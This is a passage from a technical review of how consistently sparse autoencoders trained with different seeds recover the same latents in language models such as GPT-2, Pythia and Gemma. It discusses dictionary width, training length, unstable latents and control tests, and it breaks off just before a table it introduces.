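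The 19-of-19 rule probably explains only about half the gap. In the analysis of latent explanations, about 6,500 latents had a reappearance rate of at least 0.95 and about 1,050 had a rate between 0.90 and 0.95. Extending a smooth curve through those counts suggests that the rule would lower the stable share from 52% to about 48%. The choice of anchor run may account for some of the rest, but the published details aren't enough to tell.

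The decline from 44.7% to 43.2% at layer 7 of GPT-2 is much smaller than the unexplained gap of 7.5 points, so it is best read as no change. Gemma's 17-point drop and Pythia's 21-point rise at layer 4 are large enough to take seriously, provided that the number of runs did not vary with width.

### Too many latents or too few

Song and colleagues explain the effect of width by comparing the number of latents with the number of true features. They tested this on synthetic data in which every feature was equally common, using TopK SAEs with $k = 8$:

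| Latents | True features | Recovery of true features | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When the SAE had twice as many latents as features, it found the features, but its runs agreed much less than this recovery would suggest. The recovery score includes only the best-matching latent for each of the 80 features, while PW-MCC includes all 160 latents, so the spare latents lower only PW-MCC.

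For example, suppose there are two perpendicular features, A and B, and four latents. One run learns three copies of A and one of B, and another learns two copies of each. Both runs recover the features perfectly. One-to-one matching pairs three latents exactly but has to pair the leftover copy of A with a copy of B, so PW-MCC is $(1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75$. Song and colleagues call this selection ambiguity, because several latents are equally good candidates for one feature and each run ends up with a different set.

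In this example MMCS is still 1, because all three copies of A can share a nearest neighbour. If spare copies caused the decline with width in real SAEs, one-to-one similarity would fall while MMCS stayed high. Paulo and Belrose computed both across their sweep, and the two fell together, with MMCS only slightly higher. Spare copies are therefore unlikely to be the main reason wider SAEs agreed less on Pythia.

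An SAE with far fewer latents than there are features has to leave some features out or blend them, and it can do this differently with different seeds. In a version of the test with 20-dimensional data, recovery was 0.74 and PW-MCC was 0.62. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because random directions would already score roughly 0.65 and 0.5 when 800 features crowd a 20-dimensional space. The two rows of the table are also not a width sweep, as Song and colleagues caution, because the number of features changed along with the number of latents.

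Having exactly as many latents as features doesn't guarantee agreement either. Choi and colleagues always matched the width to the number of features, using generated data with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features per example. The table gives the average matched cosine between seeds. In the skewed data, a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank.

| Latents and features | TopK, equal frequencies | TopK, skewed | L1-penalised ReLU, equal | Their method, equal |
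|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 6,144 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 9,216 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 12,288 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.96 |

A score of 0.15 is about what chance would give, so TopK went from near-perfect agreement to about chance level as the problem grew, even though the ratio of latents to features stayed the same. The other method found the features from the same million examples, so the data contained enough information to find them. The failure therefore came from SAE training, at least over the five passes through the data that each run had.

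### Common and rare features in one dictionary

In the TopK columns, skewed frequencies also reduce agreement in a small problem and increase it in a large one. TopK learns almost none of the 12,288 features reproducibly when all are equally common, but when some are much more common, different runs can at least agree on those.

Song and colleagues studied how an SAE divides its latents between common and rare features. They split 800 features into ten groups of 80 and made the probability $p_i$ of group $i$ inversely proportional to its rank. Each example drew its active features from a single group. With a width of $m$, the number of latents matched to group $i$ approximately followed

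$$D_i \approx m\,\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta \approx 1.34 .$$

An exponent above one means common groups get more than their proportional share. Their SAE had 80 latents. The last column below applies the same formula to a width of 400, assuming the exponent stays the same.

| Group, by rank | Share of examples | Latents at width 80 | Latents at width 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
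| 1 | 34% | 36 | 181 |
| 2 | 17% | 14 | 71 |
| 5 | 7% | 4 | 21 |
| 10 | 3% | 2 | 8 |

At width 400, the SAE would have half as many latents as there are features. Yet the most common group would have a surplus, with more than two latents per feature, while the rarest would have one latent for every ten features. At the trained width of 80, even the most common group had fewer latents than features, so this experiment shows the uneven allocation but not the surplus. The exponent also depends on the method of assigning latents to groups. Assigning them by activation instead of by one-to-one matching gave a less uneven split.

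Widening a dictionary can then raise or lower agreement. Every run may now learn features that only some runs had room for, which raises agreement. The SAE also starts to learn rarer features, but unreliably, which lowers it. The net effect depends on how many features of each kind a layer has, which would fit the mixed results across models. This account cannot yet predict the result for a particular layer, because nobody knows how many true features a language model has or how often each occurs.

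A larger simulation by Song and colleagues, with 400,000 features and widths from 80 to 10,000, supports part of this. The link between how often a latent activates and how well it matches across seeds was weak with 80 latents and strong with 10,000. The similarities are hard to interpret because even 10,000 random directions in 20 dimensions would have best-match similarities of about 0.75.

### Whether wider SAEs only need more training

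Width sweeps usually keep the number of training tokens fixed, so each latent gets less training on average as the dictionary grows. If a TopK SAE trains on $T$ tokens, the average latent activates on

$$\frac{T k}{m}$$

of them. By default, Gerasimov and colleagues train on a billion tokens whatever the width. That is 61,000 tokens per latent at a width of 16,384 and 15,000 at 65,536. With $k = 64$, the average latent would activate 3.9 million times in the narrow SAE and just under a million times in the wide one. Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens, so their widest SAE had as many tokens per latent as the narrowest of Gerasimov and colleagues. Its agreement was still lower than that of their narrower SAEs, but those had more training per latent, so the confound remains.

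Wider SAEs have fewer examples per latent on average, mainly because the latents they add represent rarer patterns. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens provides a thousand examples in a billion tokens, regardless of width, so the latents that a narrow SAE would also have learned keep their examples unless the wider SAE splits them. Comparing latents of similar frequency across widths would show whether the common ones agree less across seeds as width grows.

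Liu directly tested how training length affects agreement, using SAEs on layer 21 of Pythia 410M. Their widths ranged from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the activations use. Agreement had seemed to depend on a threshold in the ratio of width to effective rank. With enough training, the threshold disappeared, and MMCS reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline at every width.

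That is good evidence that undertraining can look like an effect of width, but it covers only small SAEs. The activations have 1,024 entries, which limits the effective rank to 1,024 and the widest SAE to 10,240 latents, fewer than the narrowest SAE trained by Gerasimov and colleagues. The random baseline for such sizes is a little over 0.1, which puts the final MMCS at around 0.5 for every width, so none of the SAEs was very consistent across seeds.

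Undertraining can't explain every result in the three-model table. At layer 4 of GPT-2 and of Pythia, the widest SAEs were the most stable even though they had a quarter of the training per latent, so training on more tokens would probably widen the difference. In Gemma, where stability fell with width, undertraining could explain some or all of the decline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found near-random decoders in SAEs whose reconstruction seemed to have converged, so reconstruction error would not necessarily reveal undertraining.

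A sweep that scales the training tokens with the width would separate the two effects. For instance, on layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, one could train SAEs with 16,384 latents on 1 billion tokens and SAEs with 65,536 latents on both 1 billion and 4 billion, using three seeds for each configuration. By the earlier estimate of training time, each 4-billion-token run would take about 17 hours on one H100, plus any time added by the extra width. If the stable share at 65,536 latents rose back towards 68% with the larger budget, too little training would explain most of the published decline. If it stayed near 51%, the wider dictionary would be harder to reproduce even with the same number of tokens per latent.

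## Setting the learning rate and the number of training tokens

Longer training usually makes SAEs from different seeds agree more. Agreement can keep rising long after reconstruction error has levelled off, so a flat loss curve is a poor signal to stop training. There is much less evidence on the learning rate, because studies of agreement across seeds have generally kept it fixed.

### Reconstruction settles before the dictionary

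The clearest example is Liu's small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. The SAEs' reconstruction loss was flat by epoch 20, but MMCS in the TopK SAEs kept climbing for more than 1,000 epochs before levelling off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random baseline. Stopping when the loss flattened would have meant doing at most 2% of the training it took for MMCS to level off. Liu also checked for the same lag in Pythia 70M, 160M and 410M.

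A short calculation helps to locate the cause. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature $f$ of length one, and the latent that represents it has a decoder vector $d$ with cosine $c$ to $f$. With the best coefficient, the latent explains a share $c^2$ of the activation's squared length. In a second run, the corresponding latent $d'$ is equally close to $f$ but errs in an unrelated direction:

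$$d = c f + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,u, \qquad d' = c f + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,u' .$$

Here $u$ and $u'$ have length one and are perpendicular to $f$. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, they are also nearly perpendicular to each other, so

$$d^\top d' \approx c^2 .$$

In this example, agreement between the runs equals the explained share, so the two would rise together. The lag must come from something the example leaves out.

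This leaves out the fact that real activations use several latents at once, and those latents can compensate for each other's errors. For example, the tilted pair of vectors in the earlier two-dimensional example reconstructed every activation perfectly. Once the latents compensate well, the remaining gradients are small and the dictionary changes slowly.

The example also has only one latent, so it leaves out differences in how often latents activate. Reconstruction error depends mostly on latents that activate often and strongly, while MMCS and PW-MCC weight every latent equally. Unstable latents make up a small share of the latents active on a typical token, so their directions can keep changing with little effect on the loss.

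Decoder agreement may settle before other kinds of agreement. In *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, longer training brought the decoders closer, but activation agreement and results on functional tests lagged behind. A high PW-MCC at the end of a run therefore doesn't guarantee that matched latents already activate on the same tokens.

### Training-length sweeps on language models

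All four main studies followed agreement over training, and in each of them it rose for at least some settings.

| Study | Training length | Updates at the end | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Up to 8 billion tokens | 122,000 | Shared fraction, mean matched cosine | Both rise |
| Song and colleagues | Up to 500 million | 244,000 | PW-MCC | Rises in all seven designs |
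| Lim and colleagues | 50 million to 1 billion | 30,500 | Stable share | S-shaped at $k = 64$ and 128, near zero at $k = 256$ |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 10 million to 10 billion | 1.2 million | Stable and unstable shares | Stable share rises slowly, unstable share levels off |

Early checkpoints are a poor guide to the finished dictionary. Among the latents that Lim and colleagues could label as stable or unstable, only 15% were stable after 50 million tokens, compared with 76% after a billion. A classifier they trained to recognise stable latents at 50 million tokens did poorly at a billion, with a 0.70 chance of ranking a random stable latent above a random unstable one. Classifiers trained and tested at the same checkpoint did much better (0.94 at 50 million tokens and 0.87 at a billion).

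The matching threshold may explain the S shape. By the formula above, two latents reach a cosine of 0.7 with each other only when each has a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.7} = 0.84$ with the shared feature. A latent that starts in a random direction can therefore move a long way toward the feature before it counts as matched. Many latents then cross the threshold within a fairly short period, and the slower ones follow. An average such as PW-MCC has no threshold, so it also shows the early progress.

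The ranking of designs can also change during training. In the PW-MCC curves of Song and colleagues, BatchTopK started below some other designs, improved faster and eventually overtook the Gated SAE. Its score was still rising when training ended after nearly 250,000 updates. In *Aligned Training*, by contrast, aligned TopK SAEs stayed ahead of standard ones throughout training.

Unequal training lengths can also distort comparisons between models. At $k = 64$, Lim and colleagues found 67% stable latents on Pythia 160M, 56% on Pythia 410M and 57% on GPT-2 small. But they trained the SAEs on Pythia 160M for a billion tokens and those on the other two models for 500 million. The shorter training may explain some of the gap of about ten points.

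### New data and repeated data

Training for more updates does little to improve agreement between seeds if the updates keep reusing a small sample of activations. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses a strict measure of overlap, the share of latents whose nearest neighbour in the other run has an absolute cosine above 0.9. SAEs with 16,384 latents reached an overlap of 19.8% between seeds after 200 million activations. SAEs of the same configuration that made many passes over only 12,288 distinct activations had an overlap of 0.0037%, which is less than one latent per dictionary.

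Narrower SAEs with 2,048 latents reached 30.7% overlap after training on 101 million activations, and 0.34% on the small sample. They had four times as many training activations per latent as the wide SAEs, which may explain their higher overlap, but the two configurations may also differ in sparsity.

Liu's SAEs became more consistent over a thousand epochs, but arithmetic modulo 113 is an unusual case. If each problem combines two numbers, there are only $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible inputs, so a small dataset can contain all of them. A similar number of activations from ordinary text would omit most of what a language model represents. The SAEs in *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* were also trained on stored activations with limited compute, so a shortage of distinct data could partly explain their near-random decoders.

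*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* also compares two runs that started from the same weights but used the data in different orders. Their overlap, necessarily 100% at the start, fell to 30.0%. Data order alone can therefore leave most latents without a match at this strict threshold, although this result comes from a single pair of runs.

One curve rises to 19.8% while the other falls to 30.0%. The gap between them suggests that the initial weights still mattered after 200 million activations. If the curves met, sharing initial weights would no longer give runs an advantage, at least by this measure. Both curves could still rise afterwards as the dictionaries improved, so the value where they met need not be a maximum.

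### Is the 8% plateau a true floor?

Gerasimov and colleagues ran the longest sweep, training separate groups of TopK SAEs at each budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early and then levelled off at about 8%, or 1,300 of the 16,384 latents. The stable share kept rising, but at a slowing rate. Because the unstable share was flat by then, the late growth in stable latents must have come from the group in between, the latents that reappear in some runs but too few to count as stable.

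The share of unstable latents fell mostly in the first billion tokens. It was 9.8% in the main setting at that point, so ten times as much training removed at most about 300 more unstable latents. Even this reduction is uncertain, because the study's width table lists 8.0% for the same model, layer and width.

A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the plateau. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, or 18 million times over 10 billion tokens. The average stable latent, active on 0.44% of tokens, had 4.4 million activations after 1 billion tokens. Some very rare latents could still have needed more data, but the typical unstable latent had plenty. The training text came from a sample of about 10 billion tokens, so the longest runs would not have needed to repeat much of it either.

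The plateau's level depends on the configuration. Halving $k$ to 32 lowered the unstable share to 5.3% after only a billion tokens, though it also worsened reconstruction. In the L1-penalised ReLU SAEs, the unstable share was less than 1%. The 8% figure therefore can't be a general limit for SAEs, or even for this layer of GPT-2.

It is harder to judge whether the learning rate contributes. Gerasimov and colleagues kept the hyperparameters fixed across the sweep and don't give a learning rate in their description of the training setup. At a constant rate, differences between batches keep changing the weights, which can drift most in directions that have little effect on the loss. Lowering the rate would reduce this drift but could also leave a latent closer to its random starting direction, so the plateau could rise or fall.

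Some of the disagreement between seeds may come from the training objective. In the synthetic test where 20 features shared a plane, SAEs found the plane but divided it differently from run to run. When two dictionaries have the same loss, training on more tokens doesn't favor either one. Unstable latents on GPT-2 may have a similar cause, though the synthetic test can't establish that.

The pooled dictionary of Gerasimov and colleagues is evidence against a floor in the loss itself, because it is more stable and has nearly the same reconstruction quality, yet training from random weights doesn't reach it. However, the pooled SAE was trained further for only about 240 updates, and some of its latents had already begun to drift. Training it for another billion tokens would show whether the drift stops or the usual instability returns.

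For now, the plateau is best treated as a practical floor for this TopK recipe at $k = 64$. Changing $k$ or the design is more likely to lower it than adding tokens is. To test the learning rate directly, one could continue training several seeds from their 1-billion-token checkpoints at the original rate, a third of it and three times it. If all three branches ended near the same level, the learning rate would probably not be the cause of the plateau.

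### Agreement that rises and then falls

Agreement can also jump without the features getting better. When Liu resampled dead latents, giving them new weights during training, MMCS reached 0.888 at epoch 10 but later fell below the level of runs without resampling. Liu attributes the spike to training dynamics rather than learned structure.

The match probably arises because resampling gives both runs similar decoder vectors. A common method points each dead latent at an activation that the SAE reconstructs badly. At the same stage of training, SAEs from two seeds may reconstruct the same activations badly, so their new decoder vectors match before those latents have learned anything. Further training moves the latents towards different solutions, and the match disappears.

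The random baseline in this model is about 0.30, so an average of 0.888 would require perfect matches for 84% of the dictionary if the other latents were at the baseline. Resampling could produce this many matches more easily if the activations share a large common component, because vectors copied from different activations would then be similar too.

Gerasimov et al. and Lim et al. use an auxiliary loss, which is less likely to cause a sudden jump because it trains dead latents gradually instead of overwriting them. With resampling, agreement scores should exclude recently reset latents until training has had time to move them.

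Song and colleagues found a different kind of decline in a synthetic comparison with 16 features in eight dimensions. The L1-penalised SAE's recovery of the true features peaked at 0.72 and then fell to 0.63. Agreement between its five seeds also rose and then fell. TopK kept improving on the same data until it levelled off near the maximum, so repeated data alone can't explain the decline.

A plausible explanation is that the dictionary with the lowest loss was not the one that best matched the true features. This SAE had too few latents to represent every feature in both its positive and negative directions. Early training could bring the latents close to some true features, and later training could then move them away while lowering the sum of reconstruction error and L1 penalty. Tracking both loss terms and feature recovery during training would test this.

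On Pythia 160M, PW-MCC rose steadily for the same design. The decline on synthetic data is a reason to save checkpoints, but not to train L1-penalised SAEs for less time on language models.

### What is known about the learning rate

No published experiment seems to have varied only the learning rate and measured agreement across seeds. Song and colleagues varied sparsity but used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for every design on both language models. The rate rose to this value over the first 1,000 updates and began to decay after 80% of training. Lim and colleagues used $10^{-3}$ at every $k$.

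These two rates differ less than they appear to, because the second study used batches 16 times as large. A common rule for Adam, the optimiser in that study, scales the rate with the square root of the batch size, which would raise $3 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.2 \times 10^{-3}$. The synthetic frequency tests of Song and colleagues used a far higher rate, 0.04, and planned to reduce it only at the final step. Their training dynamics may not carry over to language models.

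The best-supported concern about a high learning rate is that it can kill latents, as Braun and colleagues found for L1-penalised SAEs. A learning-rate sweep should therefore report the number of live latents, along with agreement scores for all latents and for live latents only. Training three seeds at each of three rates, with 500 million tokens per run, would take about 20 hours in total on one H100 by the earlier estimate.

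Decay also makes training curves harder to interpret. As the learning rate approaches zero, the weights stop moving and agreement flattens, whether or not the dictionary has converged. In Song and colleagues' runs, the decay covered about the last 49,000 updates. A flat curve in that stretch is therefore weak evidence that a design had converged, but BatchTopK's agreement kept rising, which is strong evidence that it needed more training.

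### Deciding when to stop

Two runs are enough to track average agreement during training. They can share the data order to save compute. The following procedure suits a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents:

1. Start the runs from different random weights. After warm-up, hold the learning rate constant.
2. Save both SAEs at 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 million tokens, and keep doubling if necessary. On a model with 768-dimensional activations, each checkpoint takes about 100 megabytes.
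3. At every checkpoint, compute the mean nearest-neighbour cosine and the share of latents above 0.7, for all latents and for live ones. Record explained variance and the number of live latents as well. If the run uses resampling, exclude recently reset latents.
4. Continue while a doubling of the tokens adds more than about two percentage points to the share above 0.7. Two points correspond to roughly 330 latents, so someone who needs a more complete dictionary could choose a smaller limit.
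5. When the gain drops below the limit, decay the learning rate over a further quarter of the tokens used so far. A run that levels off at 800 million tokens would finish at 1 billion.
6. Measure agreement again after the decay, this time with one-to-one matching too.

An S-shaped curve is flat at both ends, so the fourth step can stop a run too early. If few latents have passed 0.7 but the mean cosine is still rising, training should continue. If both measures remain near the random baseline, as they might in a failed configuration, the trainer should check for dead latents or too little distinct data before adding more tokens.

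If agreement falls across two successive checkpoints while explained variance holds steady, the earlier checkpoint may be the better SAE. Training a third seed to the same point should confirm the choice. Two runs of a billion tokens take about nine hours on one H100, and the nearest-neighbour comparisons add only seconds.

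## Diagnosing low agreement and checking what high agreement means

A low agreement score can come from a training problem that is easy to fix, or from an ambiguity in the activations that more training won't remove. The table lists the likely causes, starting with the easiest to check.

| Possible cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| Dead latents | The score for live latents is much higher than for all latents |
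| Unfinished training | Agreement still rises between checkpoints, and many pairs have the same partner by encoder and decoder but only moderate cosines |
| Spare latents | One dictionary contains near-copies, and MMCS is well above PW-MCC |
| Rare latents | The worst matches are mostly latents that seldom activate |
| Layer | SAEs with the same settings agree better at other layers of the model |
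| Ambiguous directions | Unmatched latents from one run lie largely in the space that the other run's unmatched latents span |

The sign of unfinished training matches Ghosh and colleagues' earlier results on small amounts of data, and they also give a theoretical argument for it.

### Rare latents

For a TopK SAE on Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues grouped matched feature pairs by how often they activate. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much each group contributes to the gap between the average cosine and 1.

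| Activations per million tokens | Pairs | Mean cosine | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 2% |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 24% |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 59% |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 14% |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | under 0.1% |

The rarest latents match worst, but there are too few of them to lower the average much. If the first three groups matched as well as the fourth, the mean cosine would rise from 0.83 to 0.89, closing only a third of the gap to 1. Cosines also vary a lot within groups, with standard deviations between 0.16 and 0.30 in all but the most active group.

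Paulo and Belrose found that agreement did not rise steadily with activation frequency on the MLP output of the same model. Their most active latents had counterparts in all eight other runs and their least active ones had none, but many unmatched latents activated more often than latents with counterparts in every run. The two studies differ in site, width and matching test, any of which could explain the different results.

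Frequency poorly predicts whether a latent is stable once the rarest latents are excluded. Lim and colleagues left out latents that activated fewer than about 76 times per million tokens. Frequency's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, was then 0.61 on Pythia 70M and 0.49 on GPT-2 small, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Very rare latents may simply need more data. If the poor matches are spread over all frequencies, the cause is probably something else.

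### Layer and site

In GPT-2, stability increases with depth. At a width of 16,384, the share of unstable latents fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10 in experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, and a sweep with 21 runs per layer showed the same trend. Stable latents were also much more likely than unstable ones to have a close decoder match in the next layer's SAE.

Other models only partly follow this trend. In Gemma 2 2B, the unstable share fell with depth, but the stable share was lowest at the middle of the three layers. In Pythia 160M, the unstable share fell between layers 4 and 7 and then stayed about the same. On Pythia's MLP outputs, Paulo and Belrose found that overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer.

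A shortage of latents may explain part of the low agreement at early layers, since widening the dictionary lowered the share of unstable latents at layer 4 of GPT-2 but not at layer 10. Agreement also depends on the site, but the direction varies by model. SAEs on MLP outputs overlapped more across seeds than SAEs on the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not in Pythia.

An agreement score from one layer is therefore a poor benchmark for another. Before changing the recipe, it is worth training two short runs at a later layer with the same settings but different seeds. If they agree much better than the original runs, the layer is probably the reason for the low agreement.

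### Different directions in the same space

Two runs can both represent a region of activation space and still divide it into different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues propose this as a major source of unstable latents. They measure how many dimensions a set of decoder vectors fills by its effective rank,

$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j},$$

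where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix whose columns are those vectors. If the vectors fill $n$ dimensions evenly, the effective rank is $n$.

In equal-sized sets of latents from GPT-2, unstable latents had an effective rank of about 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for stable latents. Latents that reappeared in at most 1% of runs had an effective rank of 450. Unstable latents therefore span fewer effective dimensions than stable ones, but still more than half of the 768 available.

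The space also recurs across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the $r$ main directions of one run's unstable latents captured nearly as much of another run's unstable latents as that other run's own main directions did. A random $r$-dimensional space would capture a share of $r/768$, or 65% for $r = 500$, so this comparison is informative mainly when $r$ is small.

A classifier that uses only a latent's decoder vector gives clearer evidence. It identified unstable latents about as well in a new run as in the run it was fitted on, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of roughly 0.7. Labelling every latent unstable would score at most about 0.2.

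### The rank-2 synthetic test

The earlier synthetic test by Gerasimov and colleagues shows how a shared space can produce unstable latents. The test has 80 ordinary features and 20 that lie in one plane. Each data point is the sum of eight features in 32 dimensions, and the SAEs have $k = 8$.

The plane is ambiguous because many sets of latents can describe it. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular unit vectors in the plane, and take three latents 120 degrees apart:

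$$d_j = \cos(\varphi + 120^\circ j)\,a + \sin(\varphi + 120^\circ j)\,b, \qquad j = 0, 1, 2 .$$

Every point in the plane lies between two neighbouring latents, so two non-negative activations can reconstruct it exactly for any angle $\varphi$. The true dictionary therefore has no advantage over this triple on data points that contain two or more features from the plane, which make up half the data, assuming the eight features are all different.

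Another 34% of the data points contain exactly one feature from the plane. The true dictionary then needs one latent, while the triple usually needs two, which takes the total over the budget of eight. This favours the true directions only weakly, because a single latent can come close to two neighbouring features. Twenty directions spread around a plane are on average 18 degrees apart, so a latent halfway between two of them is 9 degrees from each and misses only 2.4% of either feature's squared length.

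The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The latents learned for the plane had a lower effective rank than the other latents, and the spaces they spanned overlapped across seeds more than expected by chance.

Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the low figure if the test used the usual threshold of 0.7. At that threshold, two latents match if their directions are within about 45 degrees, so four evenly spaced latents in another run would match everything in the plane. Either most runs had fewer than four latents in the plane, or their latents pointed partly out of it and mixed in other features. So some of the instability in this test probably reflects a failure to learn the features rather than a harmless choice between equivalent descriptions.

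The reconstruction error still contains information about the missing features. Gerasimov and colleagues selected data points on which exactly one unstable latent was active, and added that latent's decoder vector back to the error. If the SAE has reconstructed everything else correctly, the result is the true feature. Clustering these vectors and using the cluster centres as decoder vectors brought the dictionary much closer to the true features. The method requires knowing how many features the plane contains, and retraining the encoder around the new vectors did not improve explained variance.

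Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way. Their caution is reasonable, given the difference between a plane and a space of 450 to 500 effective dimensions.

### What unstable latents cost

Unstable latents contribute little to the average reconstruction. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues set either $N$ stable latents or $4N$ unstable ones to zero, using ten random draws for each $N$. Removing the unstable latents reduced explained variance much less, and it did less harm to the model's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation.

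The factor of four is meant to compensate for how rarely unstable latents activate, but it overcompensates. By the average frequencies given earlier, the unstable group has 1.6 times as many activations as the stable group. But stable latents also tend to have larger activations, which explains part of the difference.

Gerasimov and colleagues started an SAE entirely from the 16,384 least reproducible vectors in their pool. After 2 million tokens of tuning, it reconstructed worse than an SAE that started from random weights.

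However, a latent for something rare, such as Supreme Court citations, can be important where it occurs and still have almost no effect on the average loss. The importance of unstable latents therefore depends partly on what they represent.

On GPT-2, many unstable latents respond to the spelling of words. Among latents with a passable explanation, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responds to words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy on 100 examples.

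Many unstable latents still have good explanations. About 1,020 of the roughly 1,600 unstable latents (64%) had an explanation score above 0.7, compared with about 77% of stable ones. That cutoff is lenient because 12 of the 14 test texts for each latent were chosen based on its activations. If the latent was active in all 12, a judge who always answered yes would score 0.86.

In Paulo and Belrose's stricter test, the average explanation scored 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Latents found in more runs had better explanations on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored highly. One of these responded to definite articles and other common words in formal and legal texts, and its explanation scored 0.91. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 to it, and an explanation about punctuation that scored 0.46.

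Ignoring most of the unstable latents therefore makes the reconstruction of activations only slightly worse, but it leaves a list of the model's concepts incomplete, because some of the ignored latents are easy to interpret.

### Predicting stability from a single run

Lim and colleagues tested whether statistics from one SAE can predict which latents reappear in others. They fitted a logistic regression to six statistics for TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M. At $k = 64$, all six together reached an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for frequency alone.

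| Statistic | AUROC alone | Loss when removed from the six |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding: average cosine with the ten nearest latents in the same dictionary | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Increase in reconstruction error without the latent | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Average activation when active | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Activation frequency | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.004 |

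The increase in reconstruction error predicts well by itself but adds almost nothing to the other five statistics, because it largely duplicates the average activation. Removing a latent with activation $z$ and a decoder vector of length one raises the squared error by roughly $z^2$.

The classifier fitted on Pythia 70M transferred well to other Pythia models, scoring 0.846 on Pythia 160M and 0.819 on Pythia 410M, within 0.012 of classifiers fitted on those models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics using GPT-2's averages and spreads. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, because the reconstruction statistic varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 and dominated the result.

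These scores exclude latents that reappeared in only one of the two other runs, and those are presumably the hardest to classify. Training a second SAE is also a more direct test and takes no more compute than training the first. The classifier is most useful when the reader has a published SAE they can't retrain and needs to decide which latents to treat with suspicion.

### Crowded latents and the shared-space account

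Lim and colleagues found that latents with close neighbours reappeared more often across runs, and that crowding was the best single predictor of reappearance on GPT-2. They had expected crowded latents to be less stable, because every run would have to find an isolated direction, whereas a crowded region would leave room for rotation.

Crowding predicts stability, and not merely because dense regions make chance matches easier. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other dictionary and labelled the latents that matched it most closely as stable, crowding predicted those labels no better than guessing. Stable latents and their matches also activate on largely the same tokens, so most are not just neighbours within a shared space.

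This result need not conflict with the account of Gerasimov and colleagues, because a lower effective rank doesn't necessarily make unstable latents more crowded. Vectors in a smaller space should be closer together, but there are also far fewer unstable latents. By the earlier formula for chance matches, about 1,600 random vectors in 500 dimensions would have nearest neighbours with a cosine of 0.17, the same as for 8,550 vectors in 620 dimensions.

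The synthetic test is harder to reconcile with the crowding result. Its unstable features are only about 18 degrees from their neighbours, while on Pythia and GPT-2 the unstable latents are the isolated ones. Tightly packed planes are probably not the main source of instability in Pythia and GPT-2, unless the latents learned in the synthetic test are much further apart than the features they represent. Measuring crowding in the synthetic SAEs would show whether they are.

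### Controls with random models and random directions

High agreement also needs checking, because SAE training might produce reproducible latents from any input. The earlier control on a randomly initialised GPT-2 is evidence against this, since the stable share collapsed there, although automatic explanations of its latents still scored highly.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) also reports similar explanation scores for SAEs on trained and randomised Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. A likely reason is that even a random transformer produces similar activations each time a word occurs, so a latent can respond to that word and get a high explanation score.

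*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, includes a similar comparison between trained and random versions of Pythia 1B. The trained model had only slightly higher explanation scores but clearly higher sparse probing scores. Part of the probing gap comes from the model and not the SAE, since probes on the original activations reached 94% accuracy for the trained model and 84% for the random one. The random model scored higher on another test, targeted probe perturbation.

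Agreement across seeds is therefore a better check for this failure than explanation scores. However, the collapse does not prove that all agreement on a trained model reflects learned computation. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. If a random model represents them as equally distinct directions, an SAE with 16,384 latents may be too small to represent them all and may learn a different subset with each seed.

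A harder test keeps the trained model and randomises part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions: one with its decoder frozen at random directions, one with its encoder frozen at random directions, and one whose decoder vectors each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting direction. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160.

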